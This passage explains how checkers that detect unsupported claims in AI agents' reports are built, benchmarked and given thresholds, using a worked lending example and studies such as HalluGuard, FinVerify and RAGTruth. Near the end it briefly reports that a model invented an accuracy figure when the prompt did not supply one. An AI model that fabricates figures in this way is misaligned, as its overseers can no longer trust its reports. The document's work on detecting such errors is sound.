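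MiniCheck also produces one score, normally with a threshold of 0.5, and treats contradicted and unsupported claims alike. Its training data was designed to make it combine sentences. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when read together, then wrote a document containing both. Leaving out one sentence produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. This training is useful for a case like Harrow's, where this year's debt and last year's may be in different sentences.

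HalluGuard (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) is a small language model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It can write out its reasoning before it labels a claim "grounded" or "hallucinated", and it gives a justification that cites the document. Bergeron and colleagues illustrate a contradiction with a case close to Harrow's, in which the document reports that Apple's shares hit record highs and the claim is that they fell sharply. HalluGuard also labels invented details "hallucinated", so a gate that treats contradicted and unsupported claims differently would have to use the justification to tell them apart.

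#### Model judges

A model judge is a general language model prompted with the source, the text to check and instructions. It can read the whole report, so it has the context to interpret "its debt". It can also subtract $4.6 billion from $4.1 billion and recognise a fall even if the source never uses that word.

The judge's verdict is also generated text, though, and can be wrong. *The Warrant Gap* notes that such judges are sensitive to the wording and format of the prompt. Răduță and colleagues add that a judge may rate a false statement as plausible for the same reasons as the model that wrote it. When Kovács and colleagues asked large general models to check code, the models often marked correct new lines as unsupported because those lines weren't already in the source files, even though the task was to write new code.

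Training a checker on labelled examples can matter more than its size. In *SIRIN*, a toolkit for comparing detectors, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on RAGTruth's labelled examples. It outperformed GPT-5.4-mini, which had received only instructions. An operator with a few thousand labelled reports of its own might get a similar benefit, but most don't have them.

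#### Marking the unsupported words

A claim-level checker may say only that the sentence about Harrow's debt is wrong. A token-level detector points to "rose". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.)

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is such a detector. It reads the source, question and answer as one sequence and estimates the probability that each token in the answer is unsupported. It then marks tokens above 0.5 and joins neighbouring ones into a single highlighted passage, with no need for a separate splitting step. The source, question and answer were limited to 4,096 tokens in total, perhaps 3,000 words, so Harrow's annual report would not fit.

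The 2026 successor from Kovács, He and colleagues accepts eight times as much text. To train it, they took correct answers, had a language model replace a few words with plausible errors, and recorded which characters had changed. The detector labels each marked passage as a contradiction, an invented reference or an unsupported addition. It also covers the output of software tools, where the typical mistake is copying one version number, count or filename wrongly in an otherwise fluent answer.

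Another approach is to examine the internal calculations of the model that produces the answer. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the retrieved documents influence each token, on the theory that a grounded token should depend on them more than an invented one. It also accounts for indirect support, which reaches a token through earlier tokens that already reflect the documents. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which most companies that sell access to models don't give their customers.

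### Cutting long documents into windows

Early entailment models worked on pairs of single sentences, and *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) reports that they don't work well on whole documents. The usual remedy is to split the source into windows, score the claim against each one, and combine the scores. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) found no single best window size, and some models did better with longer passages.

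The checker makes different mistakes depending on how it combines the scores. The table gives invented scores for Harrow's two claims against three windows of its annual report. The company history mentions that debt rose in earlier years and that the fleet had 48 ships in 2019.

| Window | False debt claim: support | False debt claim: contradiction | True ship claim: support | True ship claim: contradiction |
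|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet review | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Debt note | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Company history | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

If the checker keeps the highest support score, the ship claim gets 0.97 and the debt claim gets 0.60, so both pass a threshold of 0.5. The debt claim passes because the model wrongly treats the company history as support for it, and the rule ignores the debt note, which plainly contradicts the claim. The more windows there are, the more likely it is that a false claim will get a high support score from one of them by accident.

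If the checker keeps the lowest support score, the claims get 0.02 and 0.01, and both fail. Most of an annual report has nothing to do with the number of ships, so almost any true claim will have at least one window that doesn't support it. Checkers therefore normally keep the highest score. *AGSC* (2026), which uses overlapping windows to compare different answers to the same question, states the underlying assumption that support in any one segment is enough.

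*AGSC* also ignores the "neither" probability and compares only support with contradiction. In a grounding check, this could let an invented claim pass. If a window never mentions a claim, the checker might assign 0.02 to support, 0.01 to contradiction and 0.97 to neither. Without the 0.97, support becomes 0.02 ÷ 0.03, or 67%.

HallDetect looks for support and contradiction separately. For a claim c and windows k,

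score(c) = max over k of P(support) − max over k of P(contradiction).

The two maximums can come from different windows. Harrow's debt claim scores 0.60 − 0.96 = −0.36, so the accidental support is no longer enough for it to pass. The true ship claim scores only 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27, because the old fleet figure looks like a contradiction. A claim the source never mentions scores near zero.

HallDetect cuts every source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes 31 windows. This suits the news articles of 700 to 800 words in its main test, where the smallest windows are about 50 words long. With a 200-page annual report, the smallest window would be more than 12 pages. Longer sources are a problem for other checkers too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), every detector did worse once the source exceeded 5,000 characters.

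### From claim scores to one verdict

The gate may need a single verdict on the whole report. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) describes taking either the average score or the lowest. The lowest is a sensible choice here because every claim in a report should have support, though one window is enough to support a claim.

Suppose a report contains 20 claims. Nineteen score 0.95, and the twentieth, an invented loan extension, scores 0.01. The average score is 0.90, which looks excellent. Judging the report by its lowest score, 0.01, would stop it, but a single mistake by the checker could then stop a good report too.

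HallDetect's rule lies between these. If any claim scores zero or less, the whole report gets the worst possible hallucination score, 1. Otherwise, the report's score is one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores. HallDetect flags any report that scores above 0.5. Any report containing Harrow's debt claim would therefore score 1 and be flagged. HallDetect can also flag a report whose claims are all true. For example, a report consisting only of the ship claim would score 1 − 0.27 = 0.73.

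But the invented loan extension could get through. If nineteen claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.76 and the hallucination score is only 0.24. Oukelmoun and colleagues designed the rule to catch contradictions even if it also raised false alarms, and it does catch them. In a long report, though, it can still pass a claim that the source never mentions.

### Letting only proven errors cause a rejection

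Another way to combine checks is to let only some of them reject an answer. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking financial agents' numerical answers, has three verdicts: accept, reject and abstain. Only a deterministic check, one that follows fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input, can cause a rejection. If an entailment model reports a failure, the system abstains.

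A language model first prepares the inputs. For every number, it records a word-for-word quotation from the evidence along with the period, unit, company and accounting basis. A program confirms that the quotation exists and contains the number, and discards it otherwise. Fixed rules then decide which of five groups of checks apply:

- whether the cited information was public by the relevant date
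- whether the numbers come from the evidence
- whether the figures being compared use the same period, unit and basis
- whether the arithmetic is right
- whether the formula is the correct one for the measure

FinVerify accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes. It rejects the answer if any check proves a violation, and abstains if evidence is missing.

Where official filings provide the figures and the formula, a program called Z3 tests whether the reported value v is consistent with them. It takes the filed inputs x, calculates f(x), and requires

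|f(x) − v| ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. For Harrow, the change in debt is 4.1 − 4.6 = −$0.5 billion, so a rule that compares the sign with the word "rose" could prove the error. If the 2024 figure were missing, such a gate should abstain, even if an entailment model was confident that the claim was false. One of the real errors that Guan and colleagues collected is similar: an agent calculated a change of −$6 million in Citibank's pension expense and reported it as an increase.

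Recalculation alone would catch few errors. Of 190 wrong answers in a set of agent records called Agent Finance Reasoning, a language model attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two to arithmetic or accounting mistakes. Nobody checked those labels by hand.

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also prepares FinVerify's inputs. The percentages in the table exclude abstentions. "Right" means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

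| Test | FinVerify: decisions right | Judge: decisions right | FinVerify: correct answers rejected | Judge: correct answers rejected | FinVerify: abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 70.3% | 62.9% | 65 | 12 | 67 |
| XBRLFiling | 97.0% | 58.0% | 17 | 247 | 4 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 80.0% | 52.2% | 6 | 22 | 17 |
| FinQA | 81.6% | 37.7% | 46 | 333 | 83 |
| TAT-QA | 90.0% | 40.7% | 13 | 338 | 39 |

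XBRLFiling suits this design best because American companies file the relevant figures in a form that programs can read. FinVerify accepted only one of the 96 wrong numerical answers there. On FinQA and TAT-QA, where the evidence is just a passage and a table, it was much less likely than the judge to reject correct answers, but it rejected only 25 wrong answers on FinQA and four on TAT-QA.

Agent Finance Reasoning is closest to a retrieval agent's work, since its 357 answers come from agents that searched for data over many steps. FinVerify accepted 21 of the 190 wrong answers, while the judge accepted 120. But FinVerify accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, while the judge accepted 155. A lender that used FinVerify instead of the judge would receive far fewer wrong reports but would need another way to handle most of the correct ones.

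FinVerify rejected 65 correct answers, so its "proof" of a violation isn't always reliable. The rules are deterministic, but a language model supplies their inputs. If the model assigns a figure to the wrong year, the rules can report a violation that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. On this test, the system also treats a missing part of an answer as a violation, which may account for some of the 65 rejections.

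The comparison favours FinVerify in two ways. On three of the five tests, it had company filings or tables that the judge did not. Its five groups of checks are also based on the same 190 wrong answers that appear in the Agent Finance Reasoning test. A stronger judge with the same documents might remove much of FinVerify's advantage.

### Cost and delay

Matching needs no language model and costs almost nothing. Embeddings need a small model but are still cheaper than entailment checks. Tang and colleagues priced the more expensive methods on about 13,000 claims in 2024:

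| Checker | Cost |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck (largest version) | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | $107 |
| GPT-4, after resolving pronouns | $161 |
| GPT-4, after splitting claims | $212 |

These models are all old now, and prices have changed. At the old prices, checking a report with 20 claims using GPT-4 would have cost about 16 cents, which hardly matters for a large loan. But for an operator that checks millions of short messages a day, the price difference between a small entailment model and a large judge matters a great deal.

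Splitting text into smaller parts multiplies the number of comparisons a checker must make. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. HallDetect needs up to 31 comparisons per claim, or 620 for a 20-claim report. Each comparison is quick because the entailment model has only 435 million parameters and reads the text once without writing anything, but Oukelmoun and colleagues did not time it. They acknowledge that a single call to a large model that reads the whole source might be faster.

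Kovács and Recski report that LettuceDetect handles 30 to 60 examples per second on one graphics processor. A judge that writes out its reasoning takes longer because it produces its answer one token at a time. HalluGuard also works this way, although its users can switch the reasoning off. A gate can check separate claims at the same time, but only after it has finished splitting the report into claims. If it uses one language model to split the report and another to judge the claims, the decision agent has to wait for at least two model calls in a row.

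## How often checkers are wrong

Researchers measure a checker's errors by running it on a benchmark, a collection of text that people have already labelled as grounded or ungrounded. The results depend on who wrote the text, how carefully people labelled it, and whether the ungrounded claims arose naturally or someone planted them.

### Three benchmarks

RAGTruth holds 17,790 answers that six models wrote from supplied material, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). The models, all from 2023, answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news articles and described businesses from structured records. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that human annotators marked the ungrounded words and classified each marked passage as either a contradiction or an unsupported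 addition, and as either evident or subtle. The errors are natural, since nobody asked the models to make them.

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven collections, including RAGTruth, to test what its *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls grounded factuality, meaning whether evidence documents support a statement. People labelled all 29,320 claims in the test set, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) breaks these down by collection. RAGTruth supplies 16,371 claims, of which only 7.8% are ungrounded, although about 35% of RAGTruth's test answers contain an error. The other collections include summaries of news and meetings, answers from AI search engines and sentences from Wikipedia. The leaderboard averages the eleven scores equally, so Wikipedia's 358 claims count as much as RAGTruth's 16,371.

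*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduces TRIVIA+, a dataset from Amazon. Three models answered questions from five older datasets, using source material that averages 9,300 characters and runs up to 94,000, compared with a maximum of 2,800 for RAGTruth's question-answering sources. Eighteen trained annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence, with two to six votes on each. They needed several votes because a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time.

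The errors in TRIVIA+ are also natural, but the dataset includes only questions on which one of the models had given an answer that shared few words with the reference answer. About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are ungrounded, but this isn't a base rate because the questions were selected to find errors.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The Amazon team reports its results as F1 scores. With precision P and detection rate R,

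F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The lender's gate in the earlier example had a precision of 64% and a recall (detection rate) of 80%, which gives an F1 of 0.71.

For comparison, the team also tested its checkers on HaluEval, an older benchmark for which GPT-3.5 was told to write wrong answers. The table shows two of the checkers. Mistral 7B is a small model that the team trained on labelled examples from each benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, acted as a judge with only written instructions. The false-positive rates were calculated from the paper's other figures.

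| Checker | Benchmark | F1 | Precision | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | HaluEval (planted) | 0.996 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| Trained model | RAGTruth questions (natural) | 0.671 | 64.4% | 70.0% | 9% |
| Trained model | TRIVIA+ (natural) | 0.663 | 58.1% | 77.2% | 30% |
| Model judge | HaluEval (planted) | 0.825 | 78.3% | 87.2% | 24% |
| Model judge | RAGTruth questions (natural) | 0.617 | 48.2% | 85.6% | 21% |
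| Model judge | TRIVIA+ (natural) | 0.694 | 60.1% | 82.1% | 29% |

The trained model is almost perfect on planted errors, but no checker in the study reached 0.7 on natural ones. The model seems to have learned what planted errors look like. When the team mapped the answers using an entailment model's embeddings, HaluEval's planted errors were separate from the correct answers, while the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed with correct ones.

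The judge's F1 fell from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth, even though it caught nearly the same share of errors on both and wrongly flagged a smaller share of sound answers on RAGTruth. Its F1 fell because only about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test are wrong, compared with half of HaluEval's. As with the lender's gate, precision drops when errors are rarer, and this lowers F1. F1 scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared unless the benchmarks have similar shares of errors. The trained model, however, did detect errors less well on RAGTruth, where it missed 30% of the natural errors, compared with under 1% of the planted ones.

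Experiments that plant errors in a chain of agents may have the same weakness. Singh and Pawar, for instance, tested their gates on planted figures, which could be easier to spot than the mistakes a retrieval agent makes by itself.

Checkers also do worse on long sources. On TRIVIA+, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower for sources over 5,000 characters than for those under 1,000. The judge's F1 fell least, from 0.712 to 0.621. The largest drop, from 0.739 to 0.508, was for a method that asks a model the same question several times and checks whether its answers agree. Some of the decline could again come from long sources having a different share of errors. But Hobbs and Hinson found a similar pattern with a measure that doesn't depend on that share. Two commercial checkers scored about 80% on LLM-AggreFact documents under 200 words and about 74.5% on those of 800 words or more, though the mix of collections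 also changes with length.

### Two error rates in one score

That measure is balanced accuracy, the standard score on LLM-AggreFact:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2.

Guessing gives 50%, whatever the share of errors.

Bergeron and colleagues published both error rates for HalluGuard on RAGTruth's claims in October 2025. HalluGuard caught 984 ungrounded claims and missed 282, a detection rate of 77.7%. It also wrongly flagged 1,396 of about 15,000 grounded claims, a false-positive rate of 9.3%.

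The two rates average 84.2%, but the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The counts are 60 short of the benchmark's total, and counting those 60 as mistakes lowers the average to 84.0%. The missing 60 are probably badly formatted outputs, which Bergeron and colleagues score as wrong.

The HalluGuard paper compares its model with two larger checkers, using scores from the public leaderboard. MiniCheck-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, scores 84.0% on RAGTruth and averages 77.4% across LLM-AggreFact. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, scores 82.2% and averages 76.5%. MiniCheck-7B's average is only 0.9 points higher, and more than half of that difference comes from the 358 Wikipedia claims, where it leads by 6.4 points. Granite Guardian is ahead on six of the eleven collections.

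MiniCheck-7B set the record when the leaderboard opened, but it no longer leads. On 15 November 2026 the highest published average was 79.5%, by Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. It is a "decision model", which answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of generating text. The next four systems are also decision models, and all five are within a point of each other. Progress has been uneven:

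| Collection | MiniCheck-7B | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 84.0% | 90.5% |
| Wikipedia claims | 83.0% | 87.1% |
| News summaries (CNN) | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Expert questions (ExpertQA) | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Average of all eleven | 77.4% | 79.5% |

Hobbs and Hinson's own product, GauntletScore, averaged 79.51% in November 2026. It runs each claim through several models and accepts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson put the margin of error at about one point either way, so the product is level with nimble-v4-max.

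GauntletScore and one of the commercial models inside it, which the paper calls Reader B, are also level on RAGTruth, at 87.8% and 87.9%. But they make very different mistakes:

| On RAGTruth's claims | GauntletScore | Reader B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded claims missed | 9.2% | 16.7% |
| Grounded claims wrongly flagged | 15.1% | 7.5% |

GauntletScore caught about 95 more ungrounded claims than Reader B but wrongly flagged about 1,150 more grounded ones. A lender that mainly fears approving bad loans might accept that tradeoff, but one that processes thousands of routine applications probably wouldn't. Balanced accuracy can't help either lender choose, because the two checkers score the same on it. The term "true-positive rate" can also mislead, because Hobbs and Hinson call supported claims positive, while Bergeron and colleagues do the reverse. In Hobbs and Hinson's paper, it means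 the share of grounded claims that pass.

General models used as judges no longer clearly perform worse than specialized checkers. Hobbs and Hinson tested one unnamed frontier model on a sample of 2,992 LLM-AggreFact claims. It caught 79.5% of the ungrounded claims and wrongly flagged 20.3% of the grounded ones, for a balanced accuracy of 79.6%.

A newer judge can be stricter than an older one. *DeepSciVerify* (2026), which describes a system for checking scientific claims against the papers they cite, compared models on 565 claims in May 2026. GPT-5.4 labelled 62% of the supported claims as supported and another 33% as lacking enough information. GPT-4, which is three years older, labelled 81% of them as supported. But GPT-5.4 was better at identifying claims for which the evidence really was missing (81% against 74%).

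### When the labels are wrong

All these rates count a checker as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human label. *Verify with Caution* (2025), an analysis of checkers on LLM-AggreFact, acknowledges that it assumes the labels are highly accurate, and suggests looking for wrong labels where a strong checker disagrees with them.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong labels among 1,749 claims from fourteen benchmarks, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four models judged every claim. When a model disagreed with the label, three model judges rated its reasoning, and people then reviewed the 344 claims on which the reasoning had passed. The reviewers judged that the label was wrong in 117 cases, the label was debatable in 159, and the model was wrong in 68.

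That makes at least 6.7% of the labels wrong and 9.1% ambiguous. Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". After the team fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck-7B dropped from second place to fifth, behind OpenAI's o1 among others. Every model's score rose, which isn't surprising, since people checked only the labels that a model had flagged.

RAGTruth's labels have the opposite problem. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. The researchers then reviewed RAGTruth's test answers more widely. Two of them examined each of the 1,546 answers where a model disagreed with the original label, and the number of hallucination cases rose to 1.68 times the original count.

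The effect of labelling errors on a checker's measured error rates depends on which way the labels are wrong. Suppose auditors test the lender's gate from the earlier example, which actually catches 80 of 100 ungrounded reports and wrongly flags 45 of 900 grounded ones. The table shows what they would measure if they mislabelled 40 reports.

| Auditors' mistake | Measured detection rate | Measured false-positive rate |
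|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5.0% |
| They overlook 40 ungrounded reports, of which the gate flags 32 | 80% | 8.2% |
| They overlook 40 subtle cases, of which the gate flags only 24 | 93% | 7.3% |
| They mark 40 grounded reports as ungrounded, of which the gate flags 2 | 59% | 5.0% |

When the gate flags an error that the auditors missed, its correct flag is counted as false. If the gate tends to miss the same subtle errors as the auditors, its measured detection rate is also too high. Some of the 1,396 HalluGuard flags counted as false on RAGTruth may therefore be correct, and its true detection rate could be below 77.7%.

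Results on the corrected labels suggest that many checkers miss subtle errors. On the 408 re-annotated answers, Vectara's HHEM caught 27% of the flawed answers and LettuceDetect caught 23%. On the wider set that Yu and colleagues corrected, the rates were 61% and 55%. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, so it may miss the same errors the annotators missed. Yu and colleagues' own detector did much better, catching 72% on the 408 answers and 92% on the wider set, but they also wrote the labels for the wider set.

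People can be swayed by a model's arguments, too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two adjudicators reviewed news summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label didn't all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one benchmark and 87% on another. But they could see the models' reasons while deciding, and the models' verdicts counted as votes when the adjudicators couldn't agree.

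Letting a model write the labels outright is worse. When the Amazon team tested a Claude judge prompted with a few examples, it got an F1 of 0.93 against labels from a commercial model but only 0.69 against the human labels.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether the checker or the label is wrong. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave three model judges 176 RAGTruth answers that the annotators had labelled clean. The judges agreed with that label for only 26%, 22% and 2% of the answers. A separate detector had already flagged all 176, so they weren't typical clean answers. They could be sound answers that look suspicious, or flawed ones that the annotators missed.

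### Messages from one agent to another

None of the three benchmarks contains messages that one agent wrote for another. An operator who relies on their scores assumes that a checker will do about as well on different text, and that assumption can fail even within one benchmark. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents an agent system for research groups, tested a small version of MiniCheck on 120 RAGTruth answers before using it. The chance that MiniCheck scored a flawed answer worse than a sound one was 0.950 for question answering, but only 0.708 and 0.723 for the other two tasks. One page of a retrieval agent's report on Marlow might mix all three tasks by answering a question, summarising a document and describing a table of figures.

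The models that write the text have also changed, but models newer than RAGTruth's six still add unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson cite a Vectara leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising documents. These models may make different errors from those of 2023, so a checker trained on the older errors could miss them.

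Benchmarks and operators can also define errors differently. TRIVIA+ has a label for "supplementary" sentences and counts them as faithful, whereas a strict gate might stop them. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, so they accepted true details missing from the reference answer. Seven model judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, labelled the same answers. When prompted to check whether the reference supported the answer, the judges tended to flag true additions as hallucinations. Most came closer to the annotators' labels when prompted to check factual correctness instead. A grounding check should usually use the stricter test of whether the reference supports the answer, but a false-positive rate measured under one definition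 won't apply under the other.

Judges that agree on which text is better can still disagree on how good it is. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two people and three models scored 73 claims by research agents on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first person 56% of the time, close to the second person's 58%. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the first person 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19%, and both tended to score higher. All three models still ranked the research agents in the same order as the first person did. That agreement is enough for choosing the best agent, but a gate has to decide whether each message passes.

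Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, found the same problem with Jev, one of the five leading decision models. They tested it on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of AI misbehaviour, including unsupported claims. Jev was good at ranking bad outputs above good ones, but its probabilities were often too high or too low overall, so a cut-off of 0.5 worked better on some benchmarks than on others. They recommend setting the cut-off using ten labelled examples from the task at hand.

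*DeepFact* (2026) comes closest to testing checkers on a retrieval agent's output. It covers research reports that AI agents write after searching for sources. Its own verifier judged 83.4% of the claims correctly, compared with 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. The same team built the benchmark and the verifier, so the gap may be smaller on other benchmarks. People also find the reports hard to check. Experts reached only 90.9% accuracy when they audited existing verdicts over several rounds, and they were less accurate when they labelled claims in a single pass.

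## Choosing how strict the gate should be

The right threshold for a gate depends on what each kind of mistake costs and on how many ungrounded messages there are to catch.

### When a block is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a message is ungrounded, given the checker's output. Let B be the cost of a false block and M the cost of a missed error, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because a block is a mistake only if the message is grounded. Passing it has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pM > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

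p > B / (B + M).

This is a standard result in cost-sensitive learning, the subject of Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the gate should block any message that is more likely ungrounded than not. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false block, the gate should block any message with more than a 10% chance of being ungrounded.

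Suppose a false block costs the lender £60 in staff time and delay. If the decision agent only uses the report to put Marlow's application in one of two queues, a mistake costs £20 for a loan officer to correct, so the threshold is 60/80, or 75%. If the agent instead pays out the loan, and a mistaken payment costs the lender an average of £30,000 it can't recover, the threshold is 60/30,060, or about 0.2%. The same report can need very different gates, so an operator should set the threshold for each action, not for each agent.

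M should be the average harm from a missed error, not the worst case, since some missed errors disappear later in the chain and do no harm.

B can change too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a system that sends risky actions to a human reviewer, who becomes less reliable as cases accumulate. Each false alarm then does additional harm by making the reviewer a little more likely to overlook the next real error. The best threshold therefore depends on how many cases the reviewer has already received.

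The rule also changes if correct blocks cost money. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) analyses a language model that can act on its own prediction or hand the case to a person. The person's time costs the same whether or not the handover was necessary, so the threshold becomes B/M. If an error costs four times as much as a handover, the model should hand over any case with more than a 25% chance of error, compared with 20% under the first rule. The two thresholds converge as M grows relative to B.

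Both rules need an accurate p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the probability moves the effective threshold by the same amount. If a checker understates every probability by 10 percentage points, a gate set to 20% blocks only messages with a true probability above 30%.

They also tested how eight language models make this choice without a fixed rule. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved an application, and then chose whether to act or hand over. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while four other models still handed over half of theirs when it was above 90%.

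Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as a handover raised its share of cost-optimal choices only from 62% to 64%, although the share reached 79% when the model could also reason at length. Training on worked cost calculations raised it to 100%, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Without that number, the model made one up, and the share fell to about 84%. The difficult part is estimating p. An ordinary program can do the rest of the arithmetic, so there is little reason to leave the threshold to a language model.

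### A thousand messages

If a checker gives only a verdict, the operator can calculate p from the base rate π, the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F:

p (if flagged) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a gate screens 1,000 messages of one claim each. The base rate of unsupported claims is 6.33%, as in Li and colleagues' audit of a simulated customer. The checker detects 77.7% of unsupported claims and has a 9.3% false positive rate, as HalluGuard does on RAGTruth.

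| | Gate flags the message | Gate passes the message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded message | 49 | 14 | 63 |
| Grounded message | 87 | 850 | 937 |
| Total | 136 | 864 | 1,000 |

Only 36% of flagged messages are ungrounded, compared with 1.6% of those that pass. The lender's queue should block a message only if the chance that it is ungrounded is above 75%, so the check is useless there. The threshold for the loan payment is 0.2%, so a message that passes is still too risky to act on, and the lender needs stronger evidence before it pays.

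This checker's verdict changes the best decision only if the threshold lies between 1.6% and 36%, which means that a missed error is between about 1.8 and 60 times as harmful as a false block.

The base rate and the checker's rates come from different studies, on different kinds of text, so the table is an illustration rather than a forecast. Bergeron and colleagues' counts avoid this problem and give similar results. HalluGuard flagged 2,380 claims, of which 41% were ungrounded, and passed 13,931, of which 2.0% were ungrounded.

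These figures depend heavily on the base rate. The table below shows them for the same checker at three base rates from Li and colleagues' audit.

| Base rate | Flagged messages that are ungrounded | Passed messages that are ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (adjusted for the human review) | 24% | 0.9% |
| 6.33% (as labelled by the model judges) | 36% | 1.6% |
| 23.88% (conversations with GPT-5.2) | 72% | 7.2% |

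Conversations with two of the fifteen agents, GPT-5.2 and Mistral-Large-3, accounted for 15% of the messages in the audit but half of the ungrounded labels. An operator that replaces its retrieval agent or its decision agent should therefore measure the base rate again.

### Longer reports bring more false blocks

If the same checker's errors are independent, a gate that blocks any report with a flagged claim has a 54% chance (1 − 0.907⁸) of wrongly blocking a report whose eight claims are all grounded.

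Reports with more claims are also more likely to contain an ungrounded one. If each of the eight claims has a 6.33% chance of being ungrounded, independently of the others, 41% of reports will contain at least one. Out of 1,000 such reports, the gate would block 690, of which 321 are entirely grounded. It would pass 310, of which 38 (12%) still contain an ungrounded claim, compared with 1.6% of the single-claim messages that pass.

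The checker would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1.2% of grounded claims to bring the chance of a false block back down to 9.3%. A threshold that lenient would miss many more errors. It may be better to block the report only when the checker flags a claim that matters for the action. If the loan decision depends on two of the eight claims, the chance of a false block falls to 18%. But someone has to identify those two claims, and an error in one of the other six could still mislead the decision agent.

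The checker's errors often won't be independent. If Marlow's accounts are a poor scan, or the search misses the page about debt, the checker may wrongly flag several claims in the same report, which concentrates the false flags in fewer reports. Suppose one report in five is difficult, with a false-positive rate of 30% per claim, and the rate for the others is about 4%. The average is still 9.3%, but the chance of a false block falls from 54% to 42%. In the extreme case, where the checker wrongly flags either all eight claims or none, the chance is only 9.3%. An operator therefore needs to measure false blocks on whole reports, because the same per-claim rate can produce very different rates of false blocks.

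A second checker catches less of what the first one misses if their errors are correlated. Suppose both have HalluGuard's rates and either can block a claim. If their errors are independent, together they miss 5% of ungrounded claims, compared with 22% for one checker, and wrongly flag 18% of grounded ones. If they miss the same claims, the second checker catches nothing new. Two checkers are more likely to miss the same claims if they learned from the same labelled examples or receive the same wrong passage.

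### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

An operator who doesn't know M and B well enough to use the cost rule may still want to catch, say, 95% of ungrounded messages. Conformal calibration can set a threshold that guarantees this. It needs only a set of messages that people have labelled as ungrounded and a score that is higher for more suspicious messages.

Suppose the lender has 99 ungrounded reports. It scores them all and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new ungrounded report is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions below, between or above the 99 scores. Five of those positions are below the threshold, so the gate has at least a 95% chance of catching the new report.

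This works with any score, even a poor one, and however the scores are distributed. It does assume that the new report comes from the same source as the 99 and that the order of the reports carries no information, a condition called exchangeability. A change in the retrieval agent, the documents or the questions can violate this condition.

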